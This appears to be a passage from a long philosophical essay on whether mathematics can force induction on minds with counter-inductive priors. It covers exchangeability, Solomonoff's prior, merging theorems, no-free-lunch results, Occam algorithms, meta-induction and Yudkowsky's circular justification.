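The limit on anti-Laplacian priors is tighter. It depends on exchangeability, an idea that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti introduced in the 1930s. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, also traces it to the independent work of W. E. Johnson and Rudolf Carnap. A prior is exchangeable if the order of the draws doesn't affect their probability, so that red, red, white is as probable as red, white, red. All the priors in the table are exchangeable except the reversed rule.

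De Finetti proved that if a prior is exchangeable and the draws could go on for ever, the mind must reason as though each ball were red with some fixed but unknown probability p. Its probability for red on the first draw is then the average of p over the values it considers possible, and its probability for two reds is the average of p². Hence:

P(second red | first red) = (average of p²) / (average of p)

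The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, since the difference is the variance of p, which can't be negative. The result is therefore at least as large as the average of p, the probability that the mind gave to red at the start. The two are equal only if the mind is certain of p, as in the monkey's case. The same reasoning applies after any number of draws, so for such a mind, drawing a red ball never makes the next red less probable.

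If there are only N draws, drawing a red can make red less likely on the next draw, though only slightly when N is large. If each red ball scores 1 and each white ball 0, let v be the variance of one score and c the covariance of any two. The covariance is negative when a red on one draw makes red on another less likely. The variance of the total number of reds is N × v + N × (N − 1) × c. A variance can't be negative, so the correlation c/v can't be lower than −1/(N − 1).

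The barrel of six and six reaches this limit exactly, with a correlation of −1/11, because the total number of reds in it is fixed. With a million draws and an initial probability of 1/2, one red can lower the probability that the next ball is red only to about 0.4999995. A long run of reds can lower it much further. A mind that knows a barrel holds half a million balls of each colour, and has drawn 499,999 reds and no whites, gives the next red a probability of 1 in 500,001.

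An anti-Laplacian mind therefore has two options, and each commits it to a definite view of the world. One is to believe that the supply of sunrises will run out. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that is certain, before any evidence, that a slip of paper drawn from a barrel each morning decides whether the sun rises, and that the barrel holds a limited number of slips marked "Yes". If it starts with 100 "Yes" slips and 100 "No" slips, the probability of sunrise falls from 1/2 on the first day to 1/3 after 50 sunrises, and to zero after 100. Neth mentions a result by the statistician Persi Diaconis that this is the only way to combine exchangeability with a finite number of draws. Every such prior is equivalent to being unsure which urn one is drawing from, without putting the balls back.

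The reversed rule takes the other option. It always gives a forecast, but the probability it assigns to a sequence depends on the order of the draws. For example, red, red, white has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/8, while red, white, red has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. A mind with this prior reasons like a roulette player who thinks that black is due after a run of reds.

It can be reasonable to pay attention to order, and the roulette player's view is peculiar because of the particular way it does so. Neth gives the example of emeralds that turn up green, blue, green, blue, and so on. A sensible observer would start to expect the alternation to continue, but no one with an exchangeable prior can, since their predictions depend only on how many emeralds of each colour have appeared. Someone who starts with Laplace's rule would keep giving green a probability of about 1/2 forever.

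The reversed rule also shows that a prior can be anti-Laplacian without being consistently anti-Occamian. It gives ten reds in a row a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × ... × 1/11, or about one in 40 million, while Laplace's rule gives 1/11. But it gives ten draws that strictly alternate, starting with red, a probability of 1/462, which is higher than the 1/2,772 given by Laplace's rule. Alternation is almost as simple a pattern as constant red. The reversed rule penalizes simple patterns only when they involve repetition of a colour.

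### Irrational or only different

None of these minds makes an error in probability, but objective Bayesians, who think that a person's information determines which prior is rational, would fault most of them. In *Probability is Subjectively Objective* (2008), Yudkowsky describes Jaynes as holding that there is only one correct prior for a given state of partial information. By this standard, the mind that says 2/7 is rational if it was told that the barrel held six of each colour, but not if it merely assumed so.

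The difficulty is finding the correct prior for someone who has been told nothing. Neth shows that the obvious method, treating all the possibilities equally, gives three different answers for just two emeralds, each of which may be green or blue. One answer comes from making the four possible sequences equally likely. Seeing a green emerald then leaves the probability that the next is green at 1/2. Another comes from making the three possible numbers of green emeralds (none, one or two) equally likely. Each uniform sequence then gets 1/3 and each mixed one 1/6, so seeing a green emerald raises the probability that the next is green to 2/3.

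The third answer uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue". In Neth's version, an emerald is grue if it is green and observed first, or blue and observed second. Suppose that zero, one and two grue emeralds are equally likely. Green followed by blue makes two grue emeralds, so it gets probability 1/3. Blue followed by green makes none and also gets 1/3, while the two uniform sequences make one each and get 1/6 each. Under this prior, seeing a green emerald first lowers the probability that the second is green to 1/3. All three priors treat green and blue alike at the start, and each assigns equal probabilities to some set of possibilities.

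Exchangeability, applied to colours, requires that the order of the emeralds' colours make no difference to the probability. The grue prior meets this requirement with two emeralds but not with three, where it gives green, blue, blue a probability of 1/4 and blue, blue, green only 1/12. Yet someone who favours grue could insist that the order of grue and non-grue emeralds should make no difference, which would exclude the ordinary inductive prior instead. Neth suggests a reply that doesn't depend on whether we describe emeralds as green or grue. If we pick emeralds at random, and their colour has nothing to do with when we look at them, the order of the colours shouldn't matter. This is a good reason for anyone who accepts those two assumptions, but they are assumptions about emeralds, and a mind with a different prior may not share them.

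Permissivists hold that rationality allows different responses to the same evidence. Pettigrew (2021) defends a radical form of this view in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*. He treats choosing a prior as a gamble for accuracy. William James said that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate goals, and that people may reasonably weigh them differently. Pettigrew applies this to priors, so a cautious person and a bold one may rationally start with different ones.

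He illustrates the consequences with an urn of four balls, either one green and three purple or three green and one purple. Someone will draw a ball, put it back, and draw again. The two possible urns and four possible pairs of colours give eight possibilities. A cautious person assigns each a probability of 1/8. When the first ball is green, she still thinks the two urns equally likely and gives green a probability of 1/2 on the second draw. A bolder person also starts with the urns equally likely, but expects green a quarter of the time from the mostly purple urn and three quarters of the time from the mostly green one. After a green ball, his probability for the mostly purple urn falls to 1/4, and he gives green a probability of 5/8 on the second draw. To learn in this way, he had to put 9/32 on each of two possibilities and only 1/32 on each of two others, and he would do badly if one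 of the 1/32 possibilities came true.

The case against the cautious prior is strong, because someone who knew the true chances would expect the bolder prior to be more accurate, whichever urn it is. Pettigrew grants this but doesn't think it makes the bolder prior compulsory, and he accepts the cautious person's refusal to learn from experience as rational.

His view seems to permit counter-inductive minds as well. His rule for choosing priors considers how accurate a person would be in each possibility, from the best case to the worst, but ignores what happens in it. For each urn, we can take the bolder prior and swap the probability of "green, green" with that of "green, purple", and the probability of "purple, purple" with that of "purple, green". The new prior is exactly as risky as the original, as long as the measure of accuracy treats all eight possibilities alike, but a green ball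 now lowers the probability of another to 3/8. Excluding this prior requires appealing to the chances, as the case against the cautious prior does.

Subjective Bayesians require little more than coherence, which means obeying the laws of probability, though most add some further constraint. In *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, de Canson (2020) considers the view that requires coherence alone, on which no coherent opinion about unobserved things is better justified than any other. She says that even the classic subjectivists, Frank Ramsey, de Finetti and Richard Jeffrey, shied away from this view.

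De Canson argues that whether the view is acceptable depends on what justification is. If an opinion is justified by how well it serves some goal, there are good arguments against the view. But if an opinion is justified only when a person's means of inquiry support it, she thinks the view is right. In Hume's example, a person who has eaten nourishing bread all her life would then have no better reason to be confident that the next loaf will nourish her than to doubt it. De Canson accepts this conclusion and calls it inductive scepticism. Anyone who says the anti-Laplacian mind is only different from us, and no less justified, has to accept it too.

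Yudkowsky wants to avoid that conclusion without claiming that a neutral judge would side with him. In *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, he imagines a lottery with a hundred million tickets and a man whose prior gives his ticket a 90 per cent chance of winning. He and we can check each other's arithmetic and agree that each conclusion follows from the prior behind it. We still don't expect him to win, and Yudkowsky thinks we are right not to. He writes that for every possible prior there is a mind that has it, but that this doesn't oblige anyone to regard all priors as equally good, and he expects the great majority of them to be wrong. He admits that we use our own prior to judge this, just as the ticket-holder uses his. De Canson could accept everything in the example but deny that it gives us a better justification than the ticket-holder has.

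## What mathematics can force on a mind with a different prior

The man who gives his lottery ticket a 90 per cent chance of winning will almost certainly lose, and when he reads the results he will agree that he lost. Evidence often ends disagreements between people with different priors in this way. Some theorems give conditions under which it must, and others describe forecasting methods that do well without a prior. But all of these theorems rest on assumptions that may be false for the minds least like ours.

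### A very small probability can be enough

Suppose a counter-inductive mind forecasts sunrises by the reversed form of Laplace's rule, on which each sunrise makes the next less probable, but gives a probability of one in a million that Laplace's ordinary rule describes sunrises correctly. The ordinary rule gives n sunrises in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1), while the reversed rule gives them 1/(n + 1)!. By Bayes's rule, seeing n sunrises in a row therefore multiplies the mind's odds on the ordinary rule by n!.

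| Sunrises so far | Odds on Laplace's rule against its reverse | Probability of another sunrise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 to 8,333 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 1 to 2.8 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 3.6 to 1 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 479 to 1 | 0.93 |

In less than two weeks the mind agrees with us. A mind that was almost sure each sunrise is like a fair coin toss would need 25 sunrises, because forecasting 1/2 every day is less bad than making the reversed rule's forecasts.

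The general result is easiest to state in bits. A forecaster who gave a probability of q to what then happened loses log2(1/q) bits, which is one bit if q was 1/2 and about ten if it was one in a thousand. Suppose a mind gives weight ε to some predictor G. Its probability for any sequence x is a weighted average over all the predictors it considers, so it can't be lower than G's share of that average:

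P(x) ≥ ε × G(x)

Taking logarithms shows that the mind's total loss on x is at most log2(1/ε) bits greater than G's. If ε is one in a million, that is about 20 bits. The bound holds for every sequence, however long, whether or not the world is orderly.

Yudkowsky used this kind of reasoning in *You Only Need Faith in Two Things* (2013) to reach a bold conclusion, that a mind will arrive at all of empirical science as long as its prior for "induction works" is not super-exponentially tiny. (The other thing in the title concerns very large infinite numbers, and he needs it for mathematics.) The sunrise example shows why the threshold is so low. Because n! grows so fast, a few days of evidence overcome any ordinarily small prior. But if the mind's prior for Laplace's rule were 1 in 10,000!, a number with 35,660 digits, it would need 10,000 sunrises, or about 27 years, to overcome that prior.

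Yudkowsky is right about a mind that has been forecasting darkness every morning. But the example in *A Priori* of a pattern that holds until a certain date and then stops is harder to deal with. Suppose a mind gives a probability of one in a million to the sun always rising, and the rest to it rising through next Tuesday and never again. Both hypotheses fit every sunrise so far, so past sunrises haven't changed the odds between them. On Wednesday morning the mind will be almost certain of darkness. If the sun rises, the mind will lose about 20 bits of log score and agree with us from then on.

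Such a mind could also spread its mistakes out. The product of all its forecasts can't fall below one in a million, so it can wrongly be 90 per cent sure of darkness on at most six mornings. But the mathematics doesn't determine which six, and all of them may still lie ahead after a trillion sunrises. The theorem limits the mind's total loss but doesn't show that it is wrong about tomorrow.

### A probability of zero

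If a mind gives a hypothesis zero probability, Bayes's rule can never raise it, because every update multiplies zero by another number. After 10,000 sunrises, a mind that follows only the reverse of Laplace's rule gives the next sunrise a probability of 1 in 10,002. By then its predictions have accumulated a log loss of more than 118,000 bits, compared with about 13 for a mind using Laplace's rule. The mind using the reversed rule still has no reason to change its method, because it gives every other method zero probability.

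The mind that believes in a barrel with exactly 100 "Yes" slips gives a 101st sunrise a probability of zero. If that sunrise happens, updating by Bayes's rule would require dividing by zero, so the rule doesn't determine what the mind should believe next.

A mind can easily have such a blind spot without knowing it. The reversed rule gives every finite sequence of sunrises and failures a positive probability, so it never seems to exclude anything. A mind with limited memory also can't consider every hypothesis, and those it never considers get a probability of zero in practice, even if it would have found them plausible.

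### When two minds must come to agree

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when minds with different priors converge. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) states it for minds that watch an endless sequence of zeros and ones. Suppose that one such mind, Q, gives a positive probability to every event to which another, P, gives one. (P is then called absolutely continuous with respect to Q.) P is certain that, as the two see more of the same data, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event will shrink to zero. If P also gives a positive probability to every event to which Q gives one, Q is certain of this too.

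Blackwell and Dubins's condition excludes the mind that follows only the reversed rule. Whenever reds get ahead, this mind expects white, so it is certain that in the long run exactly half the balls will be red. A mind that uses Laplace's rule considers every proportion equally likely, so it assigns zero probability to a proportion of exactly half. Each is certain of something that the other rules out, and no finite number of draws changes this. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) includes a proof that the condition is essentially necessary, so no other theorem could show that these two minds will come to agree.

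Shared evidence can even increase disagreement between two minds. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart (2018) that if the condition fails, P must give some positive probability to the two minds approaching total disagreement about something. For example, suppose Q uses Laplace's rule, and P divides its belief equally between Laplace's rule and the hypothesis that the sun will rise every day for ever. Laplace's rule gives that hypothesis a probability of zero, because the probability it gives to n sunrises in a row is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. After 100 sunrises, P is 99 per cent sure that the sun will always rise, while Q still thinks it has no chance of doing so. Yet P is 99.99 per cent sure that it will rise tomorrow, and Q is 99 per cent sure. Failing to merge is therefore not always serious, since the two minds can still make similar plans for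 tomorrow.

Even for minds that meet the condition, the theorem is about what P expects, and P could be wrong, since the actual sequence might be one to which P gave no probability. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) likewise notes that the result, on its Bayesian reading, is only about a Bayesian's own beliefs. The theorem also doesn't specify when the two sets of predictions must be close.

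### A prior over every computer program

A cautious mind might try to avoid blind spots by giving some weight to every pattern that a computer could produce. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff described a prior of this kind in 1964. Write the mind's observations as a string of zeros and ones, and imagine feeding a general-purpose computer a program chosen by tossing a coin for each digit. The prior probability of a string x is roughly the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

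M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over every program p that outputs a string beginning with x

The sum includes only programs with no unneeded digits at the end. A 10-digit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 20-digit program contributes about one in a million, so strings with short programs get more probability.

Any forecasting method that a computer could carry out corresponds to a program of some length L, and M gives that method a weight of roughly 2^(−L). By the inequality above, a mind with this prior loses at most about L bits more than the method does, however long the sequence. In this sense, Solomonoff's prior dominates every computable predictor. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) relies on Solomonoff's 1978 theorem that the total expected error stays finite if a computable process generates the data.

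But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Neth gives the example of a string that starts with ten zeros. In an ordinary language, two short lines print zeros for ever, while printing ten zeros and then ones requires a counter and several more lines. But someone could design a "gruesome" language in which one short command prints ten zeros followed by ones, and printing only zeros takes a longer program. A mind that used this language would expect a one after ten zeros. We would call its prior anti-Occamian, although it follows Occam's razor by its own measure of simplicity.

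Defenders of Solomonoff's prior reply that the difference disappears in the long run. A program can translate one language into another, and if the translator is c bits long, the two languages' priors differ by a factor of at most about 2^c. Each prior therefore gives a positive probability to everything the other does, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies.

That is correct, but c can be as large as we like. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that fewer than m errors are not guaranteed when the shortest program for the true sequence is more than m digits long. If describing steady sunrises in some language takes a million digits, the guarantee allows a wrong forecast every morning for more than 2,700 years. Neth concludes that long-run convergence gives us no argument, after any finite number of green emeralds, for expecting the next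 one to be green rather than grue.

*Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes*, a LessWrong post, tries to justify a preference for simplicity without counting digits. Its method is to divide probability equally among broad theories, and then equally among the specific versions of each. If there are only two theories, a simple one with 10 versions and a complicated one with 1,000, each version of the simple theory gets 1/20 and each version of the complicated one gets 1/2,000. But it isn't clear, according to the post, what counts as one theory. Ptolemy and Copernicus may have held two theories of the planets, or two versions of the theory that planets move in circles. A mind that grouped hypotheses differently could follow the same procedure and get a different prior, so the procedure doesn't settle our disagreement with it.

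### A guarantee that no machine can use

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior, for much the same reason that no program can determine which programs will eventually stop. Its defenders answer that a computer can approximate it, for instance by giving up the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth's dilemma is that they can't both give this answer and rely on convergence to deal with the choice of language.

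His argument uses a construction that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any prior that a computer can calculate, there is a sequence that starts with 0 and continues with whichever digit the prior makes less likely at each step, or 0 if the two are equally likely. A computer could produce this sequence, because it can calculate the prior's forecasts. But the prior gives each digit after the first a probability of at most 1/2, so its forecasts never come to match the pattern, and it gives the complete infinite sequence a probability of zero. For Laplace's rule the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, a pattern that is easy to notice.

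Every computable prior therefore has a blind spot for some computable pattern, and different priors can have different blind spots. Two approximations to Solomonoff's prior may then fail Blackwell and Dubins's condition and go on disagreeing forever. Accepting only approximations with the same blind spots would prevent this, but it would also rule out some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff's prior is meant to avoid. Solomonoff's prior, which nobody can use, therefore has a guarantee that its usable approximations lack.

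Neth considers the objection that someone could hold the uncomputable prior as their real opinion and use approximations only to calculate. He replies that a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior. If he is right, the guarantee applies to no mind in mind design space.

### Minds that learn only by acting

The sun rises whatever a mind expects, so even a badly mistaken mind gets evidence about sunrises. But someone who expects bread to be poisonous won't eat any, and she may never find out that it is safe unless she sees others eat it. Leike and Hutter prove that an ideal Bayesian agent can be permanently stuck in this way, even with a prior that gives positive weight to every computable possibility.

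They study AIXI, an agent that Hutter had proposed as a model of perfect intelligence. AIXI extends Solomonoff's prior to environments that respond to its actions, and it always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Rewards range from 0 to 1.

Leike and Hutter take any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow and describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but gives it a reward of 0 for ever once it disobeys. Their "dogmatic prior" puts most of its weight on this environment and only ε times as much on the ordinary mixture of environments. As long as the agent obeys, both produce the same observations, so the ratio of their weights never changes. If ε is 0.01, the agent expects a reward of less than 0.01 from disobeying, so it keeps obeying as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying.

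They apply this to an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly. Suppose the rule makes it predict only every third digit correctly. It earns an average of 1/3 per digit, while guessing by coin toss would earn 1/2. Yet its expectations about the rewards of continuing to obey the rule become accurate over time. It is mistaken about what would happen if it disobeyed, which it never does.

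Giving the agent an extra reason to explore would make it test its fears. But Leike and Hutter warn that this takes an excessive amount of exploration, including actions the agent knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. If some traps are real, exploring can lead the agent into one. The 20-bit limit therefore helps little when an agent's actions determine what it sees, because it limits the agent's forecasting losses but not the rewards it misses by never trying something else.

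### Averages over all possible worlds

In the 1990s the scientist David Wolpert proved several no-free-lunch theorems, which seem to imply that counter-inductive minds predict as well as ours. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with someone who predicts each morning, for three days, whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods, where a method is any rule for turning the past days into a prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in one.

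Two people both predict "tasty" for the first of three breakfasts. One then predicts that each breakfast will be like the one before, and is right every time if all three are tasty. The other predicts a change each day, and is right every time if the breakfasts are tasty, then nasty, then tasty. If the eight possible histories are equally likely, each person is wrong half the time on average.

Wolpert proved a similar result for machine learning, where an algorithm studies labelled examples and then labels new ones. Averaged over all possible ways the world might label things, every algorithm gets half of the unseen cases wrong. This holds for cross-validation, in which people set aside some of their data and choose the method that predicts it best, and also for choosing the method that predicts it worst. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert still concludes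 that there is no reason, before experience, to prefer the results of one scientist's way of choosing between algorithms to another's.

The theorem's result depends on taking an average that treats all histories as equally likely. This uniform prior favours no pattern, and a mind that adopts it can't learn anything from experience. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore see the theorem as comparing learning algorithms on the assumption that learning is impossible. They also mention Gerhard Schurz's objection that people who adopt this prior are not neutral, because they are certain in advance that the world is irregular.

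Wolpert argued in defence that people who use an algorithm must show that the world favours it. He added that if we also average over all possible priors, as many favour any one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he has only moved the equal weighting to the priors, where it needs justification just as much. They accept a weaker theorem, which involves no averaging, that for any method that turns data alone into predictions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well.

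They then argue that most real algorithms need a model as well as data. The model is a set of hypotheses or a prior that the user supplies. Given a model, mathematicians can prove that cross-validation is better than its reverse, and that Bayes's rule leads to good predictions. But *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) stresses that this justification is always relative to the model, and that no model has an absolute justification. The same results apply when a counter-inductive mind supplies a counter-inductive prior.

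Sterkenburg and Grünwald also draw on the American philosopher Elliott Sober's criticism of Hume. Sober held that every induction needs some assumption, but that Hume wrongly inferred that they all need the same one, the uniformity of nature. Sober's view makes the problem look more like those that scientists face, since a biologist can defend a particular assumption about finches without defending the uniformity of nature. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit, though, each assumption then needs another induction to support it, and it isn't clear where this ends.

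### Whether learning theory favours simple hypotheses

Another branch of learning theory seemed as if it might justify Occam's razor directly. An Occam algorithm finds a fairly short hypothesis that fits all the examples. In 1987 Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved that, if such an algorithm exists for a class of hypotheses, it needs only a manageable number of examples to find a hypothesis that is probably nearly right.

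The core of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose a hypothesis is wrong about at least 10 per cent of cases. The probability that it fits 200 randomly chosen examples is at most 0.9^200, or about 7 in 10 billion. If the algorithm chooses from about a million hypotheses, the probability that any hypothesis that inaccurate fits all 200 examples is still less than one in a thousand.

This calculation does not require the million hypotheses to be simple. According to *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025), the philosopher Daniel Herrmann argued in 2020 that an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers only the million most complex hypotheses, would need no more examples than an Occam algorithm. He concluded that the theorem does not support Occam's razor.

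Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that an algorithm's list of candidates must contain the right answer, or something close to it, as well as being short. Someone who starts with the shortest hypotheses and gradually raises the length limit will eventually include it. Starting with the longest is usually impossible, since there may be no longest hypothesis. Herrmann avoids this problem by assuming that every sufficiently large list contains something similar enough to the truth, but Keinath-Esmail and Louis object that this relies on knowledge a learner doesn't have.

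They are right that the two algorithms are not equivalent, but they acknowledge that this doesn't justify the razor. Length is useful because it has a lowest value and orders the hypotheses for searching. Any other numbering with a lowest value would work in principle, including one based on a gruesome language. They quote Judea Pearl, whose 1978 work informed the 1987 theorem, as saying that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

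The counting argument also assumes that the examples and the future cases are independent draws from the same source. A mind that expects tomorrow's emeralds to differ from today's rejects that assumption, so it needn't infer anything about tomorrow's emeralds from seeing 200 green ones today.

### Reichenbach's bet

Another approach is to defend induction as a policy, without trying to show that its conclusions are probable. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach did this in *Experience and Prediction* (1938), comparing us to a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could.

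Reichenbach held that induction aims to find the proportion that a series of events settles towards in the long run, such as the proportion of draws that are red. His rule is to estimate this as the proportion seen so far, and to revise the estimate after each draw. If the proportion settles at some value, then by definition, for any margin we choose, the estimates eventually stay within that margin of the value. If it never settles, there is no such value for any method to find. So induction succeeds if any method does, and Reichenbach doesn't need to assume that the world is orderly.

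The argument does count against some counter-inductive rules. Someone who always estimates the proportion of reds as the proportion of whites seen so far will keep getting the wrong answer, unless the true proportion is exactly one half. But the argument allows many other strange rules. A rule that estimates 90 per cent red for the first billion draws, whatever their colours, and then follows Reichenbach's rule will reach the same answer in the end. As with Solomonoff's prior, the argument guarantees nothing about the early forecasts, and people don't live long enough to make most of the later ones.

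A clairvoyant poses another difficulty, because she might predict each event correctly in a world where Reichenbach's rule gives only the overall proportion. Reichenbach replied that we could discover her ability by induction too, by noticing that her predictions keep coming true. Schurz centred his own argument on this kind of induction, which is about methods of prediction rather than events.

### Schurz's meta-induction

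In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), Schurz imagines a forecasting contest of T rounds. In each round, N methods each produce a forecast, and each forecast is assigned a loss between 0 and 1 depending on how far off it was. A meta-inductivist sees the forecasts and announces a weighted average of them, giving more weight to methods that have done better so far.

A standard version starts all the methods with a weight of 1 and, after every round, multiplies each method's weight by e^(−η × its loss), where η is a fixed positive number. The total weight starts at N. It can't end up lower than the weight of the best method alone, which is e^(−η × that method's total loss). And a standard inequality shows that in each round the logarithm of the total weight falls by at least η times the meta-inductivist's own loss, minus η²/8. Putting these facts together gives:

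meta-inductivist's total loss − best method's total loss ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T). Dividing by T then gives a limit on the average regret, which is how much worse the meta-inductivist does per round than the best method:

average regret ≤ √(ln N / 2T)

Over 1,000 rounds, the limit is about 0.019 with 2 methods and only about 0.083 with a million. It holds for every possible sequence of events, including one chosen by an enemy who knows the rule. The only restriction on how we measure loss is that the loss of an average forecast must never exceed the average loss of the individual forecasts. The distance between forecast and outcome, for example, meets this condition.

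Suppose the two methods are induction and counter-induction. If patterns mostly continue, induction gains a lead, and once it is 100 points ahead its weight is about 1,700 times that of counter-induction. If patterns mostly reverse, counter-induction gains the lead and the meta-inductivist follows it instead. The theorem therefore doesn't favour induction about events. To justify that kind of induction, Schurz adds the premise that induction has had the better record so far. Since mathematics alone justifies following the record, he concludes that we are now justified in relying on induction.

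This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems, because a small regret doesn't guarantee a small loss. In a world of coin tosses, nobody, including the meta-inductivist, can expect to be right more than half the time.

### What a counter-inductive mind could still reject

Schurz's theorem applies to more minds than the others, since a mind can accept it without sharing our prior or trusting the past. A counter-inductive mind can prove that if it adopts meta-induction tomorrow, starting with equal weights and ignoring earlier records, it will do at most 0.019 per round worse than the better of the two methods over the next 1,000 rounds. If it wants protection in case its own method is bad, it has a reason by its own standards to become a meta-inductivist.

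But a mind with a different prior may not want that protection. By its own prior, its forecasts already have the lowest expected loss, as any Bayesian's do. It therefore expects mixing them with ours to increase its loss, and it doesn't expect the failure that mixing would protect against. Someone who is sure that the sun won't rise tomorrow can understand the whole proof and still not want to hedge, just as we see no reason to give counter-induction an equal starting weight when we plan our day.

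The mind could also object to the step from following the record over many rounds to relying on induction in the next one. The guarantee covers the total over 1,000 rounds and allows a large loss in any one of them. A long record in favour of induction determines the weights the meta-inductivist uses next, but it makes induction's next forecast more likely to be right only if we assume that methods which have done well will go on doing so. A counter-inductive mind expects them to fail, just as it expects the sun not to rise after a long run of sunrises.

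Meta-induction also requires the mind to see how every method would have done, including those it didn't follow. This is easy when predicting sunrises but often impossible when choosing actions, as the example of the agent with the dogmatic prior shows. At least one of the available methods also has to be good. With a million bad forecasters to choose from, the meta-inductivist is only guaranteed to do not much worse than the best of them.

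None of these refusals involves a mistake in logic or probability. A mind that gives a tiny but ordinary probability to steady sunrises, and whose other hypotheses predict darkness every morning, will soon come to expect sunrises as it observes them. If a mind has always expected the pattern to break next Wednesday, that expectation hasn't yet made its predictions any worse. It can calculate exactly how inaccurate its prediction will be if the sun rises that day and still be almost certain that the sun won't rise.

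## Where the chain of justification ends

The mind that expects darkness next Wednesday can ask why we expect a sunrise, and if we appeal to past sunrises, we argue in the circle that Hume described. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (8 July 2008), Yudkowsky concluded that the justification is indeed circular, and that we should keep examining it anyway.

### The argument in steps

Philosophers call the underlying problem the regress of justification. If every belief needs a justification, and every justification needs another, the chain must go on for ever, return to where it started, or stop at something that nobody has justified. Anyone who lets it stop invites a familiar retort, that scientists rely on faith too and so shouldn't criticize other people's. Yudkowsky's answer comes to this:

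1. Every belief needs a justification, without exception.
2. Nobody can justify anything starting from nothing, or to a listener as empty as a rock.
3. Anyone who asks whether to trust induction, Occam's razor or their own brain must therefore answer with the brain and the methods they already have.
4. They should use all of these, because holding some back gives worse answers.
5. If a principle fails the examination, they should change it and look at everything again with the improved principles.
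6. If it passes, they should go on using it and stay willing to examine it again.

Step 4 borrows from Jaynes, who insisted that a calculation must use all the available information. He often had to resolve paradoxes that others had created by using different information at different points in a calculation. By the same principle, someone who thinks that induction works would throw away information if they set induction aside whenever the question was about induction itself.

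Yudkowsky then describes his own loop. He expects the future to resemble the past "on the simplest and most stable level of organization I can identify", and gives three reasons that all depend on induction: this has usually worked, one would expect it to work in a simple universe, and he can see how a brain that reasons this way might have evolved.

The words about the most stable level answer an old objection, which one reader raised with the story of a turkey. Its owner feeds it every day, so it is most confident of its next meal on the morning the owner kills it for Thanksgiving. The turkey extrapolated from a single surface pattern. An observer who knew what happens to turkeys every November would have used induction too, and would have predicted correctly.

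### Assumptions that someone may question

Yudkowsky replies to the defender of faith that people can rely on an unproved assumption in two ways. They can declare it closed to discussion, or they can keep testing it against everything else they know, even though some of that knowledge depends on it. The difference is whether any experience could make them give it up. Yudkowsky says that if the future stopped resembling the past even at the most basic level, he would probably be dead, since his brain depends on chemistry continuing to work. If he survived, he would have to start questioning induction.

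In *My Kind of Reflection*, published two days later, he gave an example of a principle that people corrected in this way. People naturally find the god Thor a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism. Physics has since given people a better idea of how the universe works, and by a more exact measure of information, the equations are simpler than a god with a personality. People corrected their idea of what makes an explanation simple while still using Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

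One reader asked whether the instruction to question everything is itself exempt from question. It doesn't have to be. Another reader, Chris Hibbert, compared Yudkowsky's position with the pan-critical rationalism of the American philosopher W. W. Bartley, who held that a rational person keeps every position open to criticism, including that policy. A commenter on the follow-up wondered whether programmers should make the policy unchangeable in an AI, so that it could always recover from a bad change to its own rules. That might be prudent, but it would give the AI one assumption that is closed to revision.

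### The sheet of paper and the Bible

Allowing circular justification raises the worry that people could justify anything. Yudkowsky imagines a sheet of paper which states that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams, about 3 trillion trillion times too much. Someone who believed the sheet would find that it supported itself. But nothing connects the ink with helium, and the sheet would have supported 30 grams just as well. Yudkowsky adds that if this were a reliable way to learn the masses of atoms, people could map the universe from a living room with the blinds drawn. They would be getting information from nowhere, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

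Yudkowsky therefore asks whether a loop includes a plausible account of how the beliefs came to match the facts. The sheet lacks such an account. For induction, the account is that the world affects the senses, the brain records patterns, and the patterns continue. He acknowledges that we use our present minds to judge whether this is plausible.

The Bible is a harder case, because a believer does have such an account. In this account, God is truthful, inspired the book, and may also have given the believer faith. Yudkowsky rejects it because he thinks the book is wrong about matters that people can check, such as how many legs grasshoppers have, and not because the account is circular. Any reason to distrust the book is also a reason to distrust its claims about its own reliability. If the Bible had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry, and had been right about everything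 else, he would take its claim to divine authorship seriously, though he would also consider aliens.

He adds that people who lose their faith begin to doubt while they still believe, when their prayers go unanswered or the story of creation stops making sense to them on its own terms. They don't first empty their minds and then judge religion from outside. A counter-inductive mind would likewise have to change by finding something wrong according to its own standards.

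### Trusting a brain because it evolved

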